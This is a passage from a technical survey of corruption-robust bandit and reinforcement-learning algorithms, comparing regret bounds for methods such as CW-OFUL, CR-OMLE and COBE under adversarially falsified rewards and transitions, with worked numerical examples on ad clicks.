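where q*(s) is the best policy's chance of visiting s and c_t is the transition corruption in episode t. This can be huge if the best policy often visits a state that the learner hardly ever visits.

If the learner knew c_t, it could cancel the error for the best policy by subtracting a bonus of c_t / u(s) from the estimated loss in each state. But the learner's bound would then include the bonuses on its own visits. The learner visits s with probability at most u(s), so these bonuses would add at most S × C_p over all episodes.

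The learner doesn't know c_t, but c_t can't exceed 2H, because the transition probabilities can change by at most 2 in total at each of the H steps. Total corruption of C_p therefore allows at most C_p / (2H) fully corrupted episodes. Jin and colleagues group the values of u(s) into ranges, each spanning a factor of two. In each range, they add a bonus of 4H / u(s) for the first C_p / (2H) episodes in that range and none afterwards. The bonuses and the corruption may fall in different episodes, but within each range the bonuses are large enough in total to offset the corruption. Over the learner's own visits, the bonuses add up to at most 4H × C_p / (2H) = 2C_p per state and range.

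The regret is then of order √T + C_p, ignoring logarithms and factors of S, A and H. It is measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight on the corrupted losses and transitions, so C_r doesn't appear. Switching to clean regret adds at most order C_r + C_p, which gives the same √T + C rate that Wei and colleagues obtain. However, if the adversary changes every reward but no transitions, C_r can be of order T, and a bound on clean regret then guarantees nothing about regret on the reported losses.

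This version of the algorithm requires C_p as an input, but a further construction removes that requirement. The theorem assumes that the adversary fixes all losses and transitions in advance, though it may know the learner's algorithm. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a bot that reacts to the displayed page.

### A small bandit in every state

Searching over occupancy measures requires solving an optimisation problem over the whole MDP in every episode. Policy optimisation often needs less computation because it runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state, with each action's loss set to its estimated total future loss. The regret against any fixed policy is then the sum of the regrets in the individual states, weighted by how often that policy visits them.

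*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) gives a single algorithm with regret of order √T for arbitrary losses and U + √(UC) when an adversary corrupts otherwise random losses. Here U is of order H²S⁴A ln²T / Delta, where Delta is the smallest gap and S is the total number of states across all steps. The second bound requires a unique best policy. Tsallis-INF achieves the same form of guarantee in a bandit. This algorithm achieves it even though it has to learn the transitions and observes losses only along its own path.

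The regret for arbitrary losses also falls when the problem is easy, for example when the best policy's total loss is small. If the losses never change, the part of the bound that depends on them disappears. The learner still incurs regret from learning the transitions, and Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Under corruption, their adaptive method has a weaker bound than an earlier policy-optimisation method, which has H⁴S²A in place of H²S⁴A. The earlier method's term is 100 times smaller for 100 states spread over 10 steps.

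*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) reduces the dependence on H when the learner sees the full reward function after every episode. Bandit updates in each state add regret proportional to the variance of the estimated values across actions. The usual analysis weights this variance by how often the best policy visits each state, which the learner doesn't control. The paper adds a bonus equal to the variance term. This cancels the term for the best policy and leaves only the bonuses on the learner's own visits. Jin and colleagues used the same kind of exchange against false transitions.

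The table shows the leading terms, without constants and logarithms, for H = 10, A = 2, 100 states in total and a million episodes. No learner could lose more than 10 million.

| Source of the bound | Leading term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier occupancy-measure method | HS√(AT) | 1.4 million |
| Earlier policy-optimisation method | √(H⁶SAT) | 14 million |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | √(H³SAT) | 447,000 |
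| Lower bound | H√(SAT) | 141,000 |

Both 2026 papers assume that the transitions are unknown but never corrupted. Their bounds apply to regret on the reported losses or rewards, so clean regret may be higher by up to 2C. Schlisselberg and colleagues also assume that the adversary chooses all rewards in advance. Seeing every reward is unrealistic for click fraud, since a platform never finds out whether a visitor would have clicked on an ad it didn't show.

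### Comparing the guarantees

The table leaves out logarithms and factors of S, A and H. The last column assumes a million episodes and sets every measure of corruption to 133, although 133 corrupted episodes could produce a C_p as large as 2H × 133.

| Method | What may be false | Comparison policy | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged bonuses, with B = C | Rewards and transitions | Best policy for each episode's own MDP | √T + C | 1,133 |
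| SUPERVISED | Rewards and transitions | Best policy for each episode's own MDP | C√T + C² | 151,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, action-blind | Rewards and transitions | Best policy for the true MDP | √T + C + C² | 19,000 |
| Jin and colleagues | Rewards and transitions | Best fixed policy for the corrupted MDPs | √T + C_p | 1,133 |
| Li and colleagues | Rewards | Best fixed policy for the reported losses | √T | 1,000 |
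| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Rewards, all visible afterwards | Best fixed policy for the reported rewards | √T | 1,000 |

The first two bounds also hold for clean regret, which Lykouris and colleagues bound first.

Enlarged bonuses seem the best choice for a shop with a few dozen states and a trustworthy upper limit on the number of false records. They are easy to compute, they cover false transitions, and C doesn't multiply √T in their guarantee. If the rewards change constantly but the transitions can be trusted, the mirror-descent methods are more suitable.

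The factors missing from the table can easily outweigh the differences between its rows. With enlarged bonuses, the corruption term is B × SA. For 10,000 states, two actions and B = 133, this is 2.66 million before including factors of H and logarithms. The shop could lose at most 2 million in a million visits worth at most 2 each, so the corruption term alone exceeds the largest possible loss.

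## Weighting observations when there are too many states to count

That corruption term grows with SA because the learner keeps a separate record for every state and action. Large systems avoid this by describing each choice with a few numbers, called features, and predicting rewards from them. How much the learner has to learn then depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of states. But false feedback also affects more predictions, because an erased click on one ad lowers the prediction for every ad with similar features.

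### Predicting rewards from features

In a linear contextual bandit, each round begins with a list of available actions, which can change between rounds. Each action has a feature vector x of d known numbers. When choosing an ad, for example, these might describe the ad, the visitor and how well they match. The action's true average reward is the weighted sum θ·x, where the d weights in θ are unknown and stay the same in every round. Regret compares the learner's action with the best one on that round's list.

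Ridge regression estimates θ by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of the estimate, which keeps the estimate stable while data are scarce. The solution is

M = λI + Σ x_i x_iᵀ  and  θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ x_i r_i

where I is the identity matrix, r_i is the reported reward in round i and the sums run over past rounds. M measures how much evidence the learner has in each direction of the feature space. The learner's uncertainty about an action is

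u(x) = √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x).

If each action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for all others, then u(x) = 1/√(λ + n) after n tries of that action, so it shrinks with n much like the width of an ordinary confidence interval. In general, u(x) also falls when the learner tries other actions with similar features.

When rewards are uncorrupted, θ probably lies in a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, which contains every θ′ with √((θ′ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ′ − θ̂)) ≤ β. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has explored and wide in the others. Its radius β is of order √d, ignoring logarithms. If θ is in the ellipsoid, any prediction is off by at most β × u(x). OFUL, the standard optimistic algorithm for this problem, picks the action with the largest θ̂·x + β × u(x), so each round adds at most 2β × u(x) to the regret. The uncertainties of the chosen actions add up to order √(dT), so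 the total regret is of order d√T.

### What false rewards do to the ellipsoid

Changes c_i to the rewards shift the estimate by M⁻¹ Σ x_i c_i. Measured in the same way as the radius β, this shift is at most Σ |c_i| × √(x_iᵀ M⁻¹ x_i), which is at most C/√λ when feature vectors have length at most 1. As He and colleagues explain, earlier defences therefore enlarged β from order √d to order √d + C, which raises the regret to order d√T + C√(dT). With d = 10, C = 1,000 and a million rounds, the second term is about 3.2 million, more than the 2 million the learner could lose at most if average rewards lie between −1 and 1.

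A single false reward of size C, in a direction the learner has never tried, causes an error of order C. But if no single change c_i exceeds 1, least squares limits the shift to √(Σ c_i²), which is at most √C. The regret is then of order d√T + √(dCT), and the second term in the example drops to 100,000. Liu and colleagues list bounds of this root-mean-square form for existing deterministic algorithms. The corruption still multiplies √T in these bounds, whereas the additive bound d√T + dC would be 10,000 + 10,000 in the same example.

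### Giving uncertain observations less weight

He and colleagues reach the additive bound by changing how much each observation counts. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (for "confidence-weighted"), runs as follows in each round:

1. Choose the available action with the largest θ̂·x + β × u(x).
2. Give the observation the weight w = min(1, α / u(x)), where α is a small constant.
3. Add w × x xᵀ to M and w × r × x to a running total b, then set θ̂ = M⁻¹b.

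(The paper refers to u(x) itself as the exploration bonus, so its weight is α divided by the bonus, capped at 1.)

The proof that this contains the corruption takes two lines. Let u_i be the uncertainty about action x_i when the learner chose it. The part of the estimation error that comes from false rewards is at most

Σ |c_i| × w_i × √(x_iᵀ M⁻¹ x_i) ≤ Σ |c_i| × w_i × u_i
≤ α × Σ |c_i| ≤ αC.

The first line holds because M only grows, so the uncertainty about an old action never rises. The second line holds because the weight keeps w_i × u_i at most α. With α of order √d / C, corruption adds order √d to the radius, about as much as ordinary noise. The argument holds for any values of c_i within the budget, so it covers an action-aware adversary.

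The weight depends on the features and not on the reward, so CW-OFUL doesn't detect false rewards. When it has little information about an action, it discounts true rewards as heavily as false ones.

### Why the regret is d√T + dC

Discounting observations slows learning, so the uncertainties now add up to more than before. To bound their sum, He and colleagues use the determinant of M. Each observation multiplies it by 1 + w × u², and T observations can only increase it so far. It follows that the sum of min(1, w × u²) over all rounds is at most 2d × ln(1 + T/λ), which is of order d. They then split the rounds by weight:

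- Where the weight is 1, the sum of u² is of order d. Over at most T rounds, the sum of u is then at most of order √(dT). Multiplying by β, of order √d, gives d√T.
- Where the weight is below 1, it equals α / u, so u = w × u² / α. The sum of u is then of order d / α. Multiplying by β gives d√d / α, which is dC for α of order √d / C.

The total is of order d√T + dC with high probability, ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can improve on either term by more than logarithms, since an action-aware adversary can always force a loss of order dC. If the best available action always beats the others by at least Delta, d² / Delta can replace d√T. The learner must know C, or an upper bound on it, to set α.

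### Ten features and a budget of 1,000

Take d = 10, C = 1,000 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let θ and all feature vectors have length at most 1. The paper's formulas then give λ = 1 and

α = (√10 + 1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0042.

An observation with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.042. If its reward is off by 1, the prediction for that action moves by about 0.0004, compared with 0.01 in unweighted regression.

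The weights discount uncorrupted rewards by the same factor, so u falls more slowly. If each action has only one feature, unweighted regression needs 99 tries of that feature to bring u down to 0.1, while CW-OFUL needs about 4,300. Observations get full weight only once u falls to 0.0042, after roughly 115,000 tries per feature, or 1.15 million rounds for all ten features. Until then, u after n tries shrinks like 2 / (αn) instead of 1 / √n, so the bonus β × u(x) is proportional to C / n, apart from logarithms, like the allowance in the widened intervals for a plain bandit.

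The table gives the regret bounds with the published constants and a failure probability of 0.01. The middle row uses unweighted regression with √C added to the radius, which is valid if no change exceeds 1.

| | 1 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CW-OFUL | 3.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Unweighted, larger radius | 1.5 million | 18.3 million |
| Largest possible loss | 2 million | 200 million |

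By these bounds, weighting is worthwhile only on long runs. In a run of a million rounds, the theorem for CW-OFUL guarantees nothing, though the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

### Rewards that aren't linear

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extend the method to any class of prediction functions, such as neural networks. They need a new measure of uncertainty, because there is no matrix M. Write z for a context together with an action, and f̂ for the function that best fits the weighted data so far. The uncertainty is essentially

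u(z) = max over f of |f(z) − f̂(z)| / √(λ + Σ w_i (f(z_i) − f̂(z_i))²).

The numerator measures how much f and f̂ differ at the new input z, and the denominator measures how much they differ on past data. So u(z) is large when some function is close to f̂ on past data but far from it at z. The weight is again α / u(z), capped at 1.

The determinant argument no longer works either, so Ye and colleagues replace it with one based on the eluder dimension, which limits how often a new input can be unpredictable from earlier ones. An input is predictable if any two functions in the class that nearly agree on all earlier inputs also nearly agree on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no input is predictable from those before it. A table of 20 unrelated entries has dimension 20, because knowing 19 of them doesn't reveal the last. Ignoring logarithms, the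 dimension is about d for linear functions of d features and at most about d² for quadratic functions.

Writing E for the eluder dimension, the regret is of order

√(T × E × ln N) + C × E

where N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. For linear functions, E and ln N are both about d, which gives back d√T + dC.

In an MDP, the learner works backwards through the steps, as in the Bellman equation. At each step it fits a weighted regression to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then adds a bonus. Ye and colleagues measure corruption by the change in the Bellman operator at the states and actions the learner visits, and C limits the total over all episodes for each step. If the reward per episode is at most 1, the regret bound does not involve the number of states and is of order √(T × H × E × ln N) + C × E, where E is now the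 sum of the eluder dimensions of the H steps.

This assumes that, whatever values the learner assigns to the next states, the function class contains the exact result of applying the true Bellman operator to them. The assumption is strong, and even a class that predicts the true values perfectly can violate it. The bonuses also cause difficulty. They become part of the next regression's targets, so complicated bonuses could make the set of possible targets too large. For general classes, Ye and colleagues handle this by computing the uncertainty from a small subsample of the data.

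An earlier method by Wei and colleagues covers a wider range of function classes, but its regret bound uses the larger measure C_rms, and its planning step is intractable in general.

### Learning the transitions instead of the values

A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them. It doesn't need the assumption about the Bellman operator, but the class of models it considers must contain the true one. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) makes this approach robust with an algorithm called CR-OMLE. The algorithm scores each model by the log probability that the model assigns to the observed transitions, giving less weight to transitions where the remaining models' predictions differ. Among the models with good scores, it plans with the one that predicts the most reward.

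Weighting is harder to analyse here. In regression, the effect of a false reward is the uncertainty times the size of the change, so dividing by the uncertainty removes it. Log-probabilities don't split this way, and they can be enormous if a model considers something nearly impossible that then happens. Ye and colleagues therefore assume that no model's probability for any transition differs from the true one by more than a factor of B. The regret is at most of order

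H × ln B × √(T × E × ln K) + H × C × E

where K is the number of models and E is an eluder dimension defined for transition probabilities. They also prove a lower bound of order HdC for linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are linear in d features. The corruption term in the upper bound matches it.

The C in these bounds can grow quickly because it counts relative changes in probability. Suppose the shop's guide normally leaves 80% of visitors interested and 20% indifferent, and an adversary changes this to 8% and 92%. Indifference becomes 4.6 times as likely, a relative change of 3.6, so this visitor adds 3.6 to C. The same change is 0.72 by the Bellman measure if future values lie between 0 and 1. C grows even faster when the outcome is rare. For example, raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.101 adds 100. The bounds also assume that the adversary can't send the agent to a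 state that would normally be impossible to reach, and that the learner knows the rewards. They therefore suit an adversary who changes the probabilities of common outcomes better than one who causes unusual outcomes.

### Noise with extreme values

CW-OFUL's radius assumes that uncorrupted rewards are rarely far from their average. Purchases and financial returns often violate this because a few uncorrupted values are huge. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* allows both such noise and corruption. It assumes only that the average of |noise|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2, so the variance (p = 2) may be infinite.

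The algorithm replaces squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This caps how hard one extreme reward can pull on the estimate. Before applying the loss, it divides each error by a scale that grows with C and with the uncertainty u(x). When corruption determines the scale, this amounts to a weight of order √d / (C × u(x)), which is CW-OFUL's weight. The regret is of order

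d × T^(1/p) + d × T^((2−p)/(2p)) × C

if C is at least 1 and the same noise limit applies in every round. For p = 2 this is d√T + dC again. For p = 1.4, d = 10 and a million rounds, the first term rises from 10,000 to 193,000, and each unit of corruption costs 193 instead of 10. The paper describes the bound as additive, but for p below 2 the factor in front of C grows with T.

An earlier algorithm had to refit to all past data in every round. The new one takes one corrective step per observation, so its computation per round doesn't grow over time. In simulations with ten features and 5,000 rounds, an adversary reversed the sign of the average reward until it had used up a corruption budget of 100. With finite-variance noise, the two algorithms had similar regret, and the new one ran several orders of magnitude faster. With heavier tails (p = 1.4), the earlier algorithm's regret grew almost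 linearly even without corruption, while the new algorithm's grew more slowly than T. The theorems for unknown corruption still require an upper limit on C, although the abstract says the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the corruption.

### When the true rewards change as well

The methods so far assume that the true weights θ never change. In an adversarial linear bandit, an opponent may pick new weights in every round, and the action-aware adversary then falsifies the feedback. This falsification depends on the chosen action and needn't be linear in the features, so the learner can't treat it as another change in θ.

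Di and Gu obtain regret of order √(dT ln A) + dC for a fixed list of A actions and a known C. The best earlier bound, by Liu and colleagues, was √(d³T) + dC. The difficulty is the one that EXP3 faced, where dividing by a small probability lets an adversary turn one false reward into a huge error. Di and Gu give each action i a radius r_i that limits this effect. If the learner draws action j and sees reward y, its basic estimate for action i is

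y × x_iᵀ G⁻¹ x_j / r_j, with G = Σ p_k x_k x_kᵀ / r_k

where p_k is the probability of drawing action k. With honest rewards, this is right on average. The algorithm chooses radii large enough that x_kᵀ G⁻¹ x_k ≤ r_k² for every action k. The multiplier on y is then at most r_i, whichever action the learner drew, so the adversary gains nothing by waiting for a rare one.

The radii never decrease, so corruption can shift the total estimate for the best action by at most a constant times C times that action's final radius. A bonus proportional to the radius cancels this shift. Increasing the radii of the actions the learner plays still adds total regret of order dC, ignoring logarithms. With the logarithms and constants included, the theorem's bound for d = 10 and a million rounds rises by about 1,100 for each unit of C, rather than the 10 that dC alone would suggest.

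### Which algorithms can run

| Algorithm | Main work in each round | Practical? |
|---|---|---|
| CW-OFUL | Update a d × d matrix and score the available actions | Yes |
| Huber-loss version | The same, plus a projection that takes order d³ operations | Yes |
| Nonlinear weighting | Solve weighted regressions over the function class | If the regressions are solvable |
| CR-OMLE | Find the most promising model among all plausible ones | Only for short lists of models |
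| Di and Gu, A listed actions | Optimise A probabilities and a matrix together | Probably, for short lists |
| Di and Gu, any action set | The same, on a fine grid of actions | No |

For nonlinear weighting, Ye and colleagues claim efficiency only when the weighted regression is easy to solve. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, although standard training often finds a good fit.

CR-OMLE's regret bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. A class of 10^30 models adds a factor of just 69 under the square root, but no computer could search it one model at a time. Di and Gu's result for general action sets, of order d√T + dC, has the same computational problem. With ten features and a million rounds, their grid may need about 10^63 actions. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve that rate.

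### The missing factor of √d

Corruption can also come from a linear model that is slightly wrong for every action, even if nobody falsifies the feedback. If each average reward is off by up to x, the total corruption is C = xT, and CW-OFUL's extra regret is of order dxT. The best possible order is √d × xT. With ten features and an error of 0.01 over a million rounds, dxT is 100,000 and √d × xT is about 31,600. He et al. left open whether their algorithm can achieve the better rate here and still keep order dC against concentrated attacks. Unweighted regression with a larger radius achieves √d × xT, but its regret under concentrated attacks is of order √(dCT).

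Liu and colleagues have since closed the difference for action sets that stay the same in every round. Their algorithm eliminates actions in phases of doubling length. Within a phase, it draws every action independently from a fixed distribution p, chosen so that aᵀG⁻¹a ≤ d for every remaining action a, where G is the average of b bᵀ over actions b drawn from p. A change c to the reward of a drawn action b then shifts the estimate for a, over a phase of m rounds, by c × aᵀG⁻¹b / m. An action-aware adversary can wait for the worst b, where aᵀG⁻¹b may be as large as d, so it can cause a shift of dC / m. If the changes are fixed before the draw, only the average over b counts, and the root-mean-square size of aᵀG⁻¹b is at most √d. The regret is of order

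d√T + min(dC_chosen, √d × C_max)

with high probability. A model that is wrong by up to x everywhere has C_max of at most xT, so its extra regret is of order √d × xT. The learner must know the limits on corruption, and it must actually draw its actions at random instead of following a fixed schedule with the same proportions.

This elimination method has to draw the same actions repeatedly, so it can't handle action sets that change from round to round, which is the setting He et al. asked about. Di and Gu's 2026 comparison of the linear results lists no algorithm that achieves both rates in that setting, which suggests the question is still open there.

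## Choosing a corruption budget when the true one is unknown

CW-OFUL and most other weighted methods take the corruption budget C as an input. A platform rarely knows how many of its clicks are false, so it must either guess C or use an algorithm that adapts to it. Guessing is suitable when the adversary sees the learner's actions, as a click bot does. An adaptive algorithm can withstand far more corruption, but only if the adversary is action-blind, meaning that it acts before the learner's action is drawn.

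### Fixing a tolerance in advance

Let B be the budget that the designer enters in place of the unknown true budget C. He et al. show that if C is at most B, CW-OFUL's regret is of order d√T + dB, ignoring logarithms. If C is larger than B, their theorem guarantees only regret of order T, a bound that any algorithm satisfies.

Without any information about the adversary, a natural guess for the corruption budget B is √T. The budget adds a term d × B to the bound, which already contains d√T, so this choice at most doubles the bound and lets the learner withstand any corruption up to √T. With ten features (d = 10) and a million rounds (T = 1,000,000), B = 1,000 gives a bound of 20,000. Lowering B to 100 only reduces the bound to 11,000, while raising B to 10,000 increases it to 110,000.

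So a guess of √T doesn't change the bound's order of growth, but it can make the bound much larger in practice. With the published constants and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound for unweighted regression on clean data is about 480,000 in this example, compared with the 3.1 million given earlier for CW-OFUL with B = 1,000.

The same approach works in tasks with several steps. Ye and colleagues suggest B = √(T ln K / E) for their model-based algorithm CR-OMLE, where T is the number of episodes, K is the number of models and E is the eluder dimension. This makes the corruption term about as large as the regret on clean data. For a million episodes, 10^30 models and E = 10, B is about 2,600, measured in relative changes to transition probabilities.

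### Running learners with different budgets

COBE, the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, doesn't require a guess at the total corruption. It runs several copies of a base learner that requires a budget, each set to a different total corruption. The base learner can be any algorithm with a suitable regret bound, such as elimination with widened intervals or UCBVI with enlarged bonuses.

The assumed totals are powers of two, starting near √T. For a million rounds there are 11 base learners, with totals of 1,024, 2,048 and so on up to 1,048,576. In each round, COBE picks one learner at random, with a probability that halves each time the assumed total doubles. That learner chooses the action, and only it receives the feedback.

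An action-blind adversary can't target a particular learner, because it doesn't know which one COBE will pick. A learner picked with probability p receives only about p × C of the total corruption C. A learner that assumes the total is 2^i can therefore set its budget B to about p × 2^i, which is the same for every learner. The table leaves out constants and assumes a true C of 7,200.

| Assumed total | Probability | Corruption received | Budget B |
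|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 3,600 | 512 |
| 2,048 | 1/4 | 1,800 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | 900 | 512 |
| 8,192 | 1/16 | 450 | 512 |
| 1,048,576 | 1/2,048 | 3.5 | 512 |

The learner that assumes a corruption budget of 8,192 is the fastest one whose guarantee holds. Multi-layer elimination uses the same kind of sampling, but COBE compares only the rewards the learners earn and never overrides their individual actions, so COBE is easier to use in an MDP, where the learners may visit different states.

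### The test that removes a learner

Let p_i be the probability that learner i controls a given round, and Y_i the total reported reward it has earned by round t. Then Y_i / p_i estimates what it would have earned if it had controlled every round. If its assumption about the corruption budget C is right, this estimate can't fall far below what any other learner would have earned.

COBE therefore compares every learner i with every learner j that assumes more corruption. Without constants and logarithms, and for a base learner with regret of order √n + B, the pair fails the test if

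Y_i / p_i + (√n_i + B) / p_i < Y_j / p_j − √(t / p_j) − B / p_j.

The second term on the left is the regret that learner i may have if its assumption is right. The two subtracted terms on the right allow for random sampling and for corruption that reached the two learners unequally.

If any pair fails, COBE removes the learner with the lowest assumed total, even if it wasn't in that pair. It then discards all the data and restarts with the remaining totals, the lowest of which now gets a probability of about 1/2. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no pair fails as long as the true corruption is at most the lowest assumed total. A failure is therefore good evidence that this total is too small.

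### A run on the two ads

Consider again the two ads with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The base learners use elimination with widened intervals, and the test has the simplified form above. A competitor erases every click on the better ad for the first 12,000 rounds, which takes a budget of about 7,200. Leaving out random fluctuations, the run goes as follows:

1. By about round 11,360, the learner that assumes 1,024 has shown each ad 2,840 times and seen no clicks on the better one. It drops that ad permanently. The other learners have less data and keep both ads.
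2. After round 12,000 all clicks are honest. The fastest learner earns 0.5 clicks per round from the worse ad, while the others alternate between the ads and earn 0.55.
3. Around round 98,000, the fastest learner's scaled reward is about 46,200, or 47,600 with its allowance. The scaled reward of the learner that assumes 2,048 is about 50,300, or 47,600 after the deductions. The difference keeps growing, so the pair now fails the test.
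4. COBE removes the learner that assumes 1,024 and restarts with ten learners, each with a budget B of 1,024. The attack is over, so the fast learners drop the worse ad one after another and the test doesn't fail again.

The table compares the total regret with that of a single elimination learner, both for this attack and for honest clicks.

| Method | Honest clicks | 7,200 erased |
|---|---|---|
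| Elimination that knows C | 550 | 21,400 |
| Elimination with B = 1,000 | 3,400 | 99,500 |
| COBE, simplified test | 11,500 | 22,900 |

COBE loses only slightly more under attack than a learner that knows C. The gap is larger when clicks are honest, because each of COBE's learners has to explore separately.

The published test is much more conservative than the simplified one. With a failure probability of 0.01, the deductions for this pair would reach about 102,000 clicks by the end of the run. The fastest learner falls behind by at most 0.1 clicks per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds, so it would never fail the test. It would keep showing the worse ad in half of all rounds and lose more than 49,000 clicks. The formal guarantee is therefore useful only for much longer runs.

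### What COBE guarantees

Suppose a base learner with budget B has regret of order √(xt) + yB + z after t rounds, where x, y and z don't depend on t or B. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, COBE's regret is of order

√(xT) + yC + z

ignoring logarithms and a term for the largest possible change in a single round. COBE never receives C as an input, yet its regret has the same order as that of a base learner that knows C.

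Setting the lowest total to √T keeps C from multiplying √T. Suppose the fastest reliable learner assumes a total of about C. Its probability p is then roughly √T / C, so the sampling allowance √(T / p) is about √(C√T), which is at most √T + C. If the lowest total were 1, p would be about 1/C and the allowance would be about √(CT).

For an MDP with few states, the base learner can be UCBVI with enlarged bonuses. The regret is then of order √(SAT) + SAC + S²A, ignoring factors of H and logarithms. For 10 states, two actions, a million episodes and C = 133, this is about 7,300, compared with about 975,000 for the bound for SUPERVISED, which also adapts to an unknown C.

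The next table lists the results by setting, omitting all factors except T and C. The fourth column assumes a million rounds and 133 changes of size 1. C_rms, the root-mean-square measure of corruption, is about 11,500 for such an attack.

| Setting | Base learner | Order of regret | Value | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular MDP | UCBVI | √T + C | 1,133 | Yes |
| Linear bandit, fixed actions | Phased elimination | √T + C | 1,133 | Yes |
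| Linear contextual bandit | OFUL | √T + C_rms | 12,500 | Yes |
| Linear contextual bandit | VOFUL | √T + C | 1,133 | No |
| Linear contextual bandit | CW-OFUL | √T + C | 1,133 | Yes |
| Linear MDP | LSVI-UCB | √T + C_rms | 12,500 | Yes |
| Linear MDP | VARLin | √T + C | 1,133 | No |
| MDP with general value functions | GOLF | √T + C_rms | 12,500 | No |

LSVI-UCB is an optimistic method that fits values by least squares. VOFUL and VARLin get the better corruption term by clipping large prediction errors, but they must search a set defined by exponentially many constraints. VOFUL's full bound is d^4.5 × √T + d⁴C. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 32 million.

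The CW-OFUL row comes from He et al., who note that their algorithm can serve as COBE's base learner. Its full bound is d√T + dC, and it improves on VOFUL in both speed and dependence on d. Here C is C_max, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in each.

### Recovering the faster rate when the gap is large

A learner in an easy problem should have regret that grows much more slowly than √T. COBE's bound doesn't show this, because its test can't detect differences in total reward smaller than about √t. Wei and colleagues address this with G-COBE, which identifies one promising policy and then checks it against all the others:

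1. Choose a budget 2^k and run COBE's base learners for a number of rounds proportional to 4^k. Record the policy that the fastest learner used most often.
2. Use that policy in most of the following rounds. In the rest, run a copy of COBE that may use any other policy, and estimate the difference in average reward.
3. While the recorded policy stays ahead, lengthen the epochs and give the copy a smaller share of each. If its estimated lead falls below the starting value, double the budget and return to step 1.
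4. Once the budget reaches about √T, run ordinary COBE for the remaining rounds.

If D is the difference in value between the best policy and the next best, the copy needs about 1/D² rounds per epoch, however long the epoch is. BARBAR fixes the number of pulls of a bad action in much the same way. Each of the copy's rounds adds about D to the regret, so the checks add regret of order 1/D per epoch, and the number of epochs grows only with ln²T. The total regret is of order min(√T, 1/D) + C, again without knowledge of C.

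This applies to tabular MDPs with a fixed initial state and to linear bandits with fixed actions. It requires a unique best policy, since D is 0 if two policies tie for best. The constants are also so large that, for a gap of 0.1, the term with 1/D becomes the smaller of the two only after several billion rounds.

### Action lists that change gradually

In many linear contextual bandits, each round's list of available actions resembles the previous round's. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) uses this structure to reduce the problem to a linear bandit with a fixed list. It assumes that the lists form a Markov chain, so the current list determines the probabilities of the next one, and that the learner's actions don't affect the chain.

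For any candidate weights v, let g(v) be the average feature vector of the action that v ranks highest, taken over the long-run distribution of lists. If the true weights are θ, following v earns θ·g(v) per round on average. That is a linear function of g(v), so an algorithm for a fixed action list can treat the vectors g(v) as its actions:

1. The algorithm picks a vector g(v).
2. The learner plays the action that v ranks highest on the current list.
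3. The algorithm receives the reward only after a delay, so that the current list is nearly independent of the data behind its choice.

The delay is proportional to ln T / (1 − b), where b is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the influence of the chain's past fades faster. In a vehicle-tracking experiment, where the learner chose which sensors to activate, b was about 0.8. With that value, the delay for a million rounds would be more than 69 rounds. If the long-run distribution is unknown, the learner estimates g from the lists it has seen and treats the remaining error as a small error in the linear model.

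When the reduction uses a corruption-robust algorithm for fixed actions, its regret is of order d√T + d^1.5 × C for an unknown C and an action-blind adversary, treating b as a constant. Buyukkalayci and colleagues compare this with VOFUL's much larger bound, but COBE with CW-OFUL has a smaller corruption term, dC, and works for any sequence of lists. With ten features, each unit of corruption adds 10 to the COBE bound and about 32 to the reduction's. So for corruption alone, the reduction doesn't appear to improve on what was already possible.

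### Why an unknown budget can force linear regret

He et al. prove a limit that seems to contradict COBE's guarantee. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R, its regret must be of order T for some corruption budget C of order R/d. So when R is of order d√T, a budget of order √T is enough to force regret of order T. But COBE with CW-OFUL has regret of order d√T + dC, which is only of order d√T at that budget.

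The proof compares two problems with d actions, each with its own feature:

1. In the clean problem, one action always earns 1/4 and the others earn 1/8. Each wrong choice adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 8R wrong choices on average. It therefore tries at least one of the wrong actions no more than 8R / (d − 1) times on average.
2. With probability at least 1/2, the learner tries that action fewer than 16R / (d − 1) times.
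3. In the corrupted problem, that action really earns 3/8 and is the best. Whenever the learner tries it, the adversary reports 1/8 instead, which uses 1/4 of its budget.
4. The learner sees the same rewards as in the clean problem and so behaves the same way. The adversary needs a budget of only 4R / (d − 1) to keep this up.

With ten features and R = 10,000, a corruption budget of about 4,400 is enough to make the learner lose more than 120,000 over a million rounds with probability at least 1/2.

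This adversary is action-aware. An action-blind adversary would have to lower the best action's reward in every round, for a total corruption of 250,000. COBE's bound uses C_max, so dC would be 2.5 million for this attack and the bound would allow linear regret. So both theorems are correct, but they measure corruption differently.

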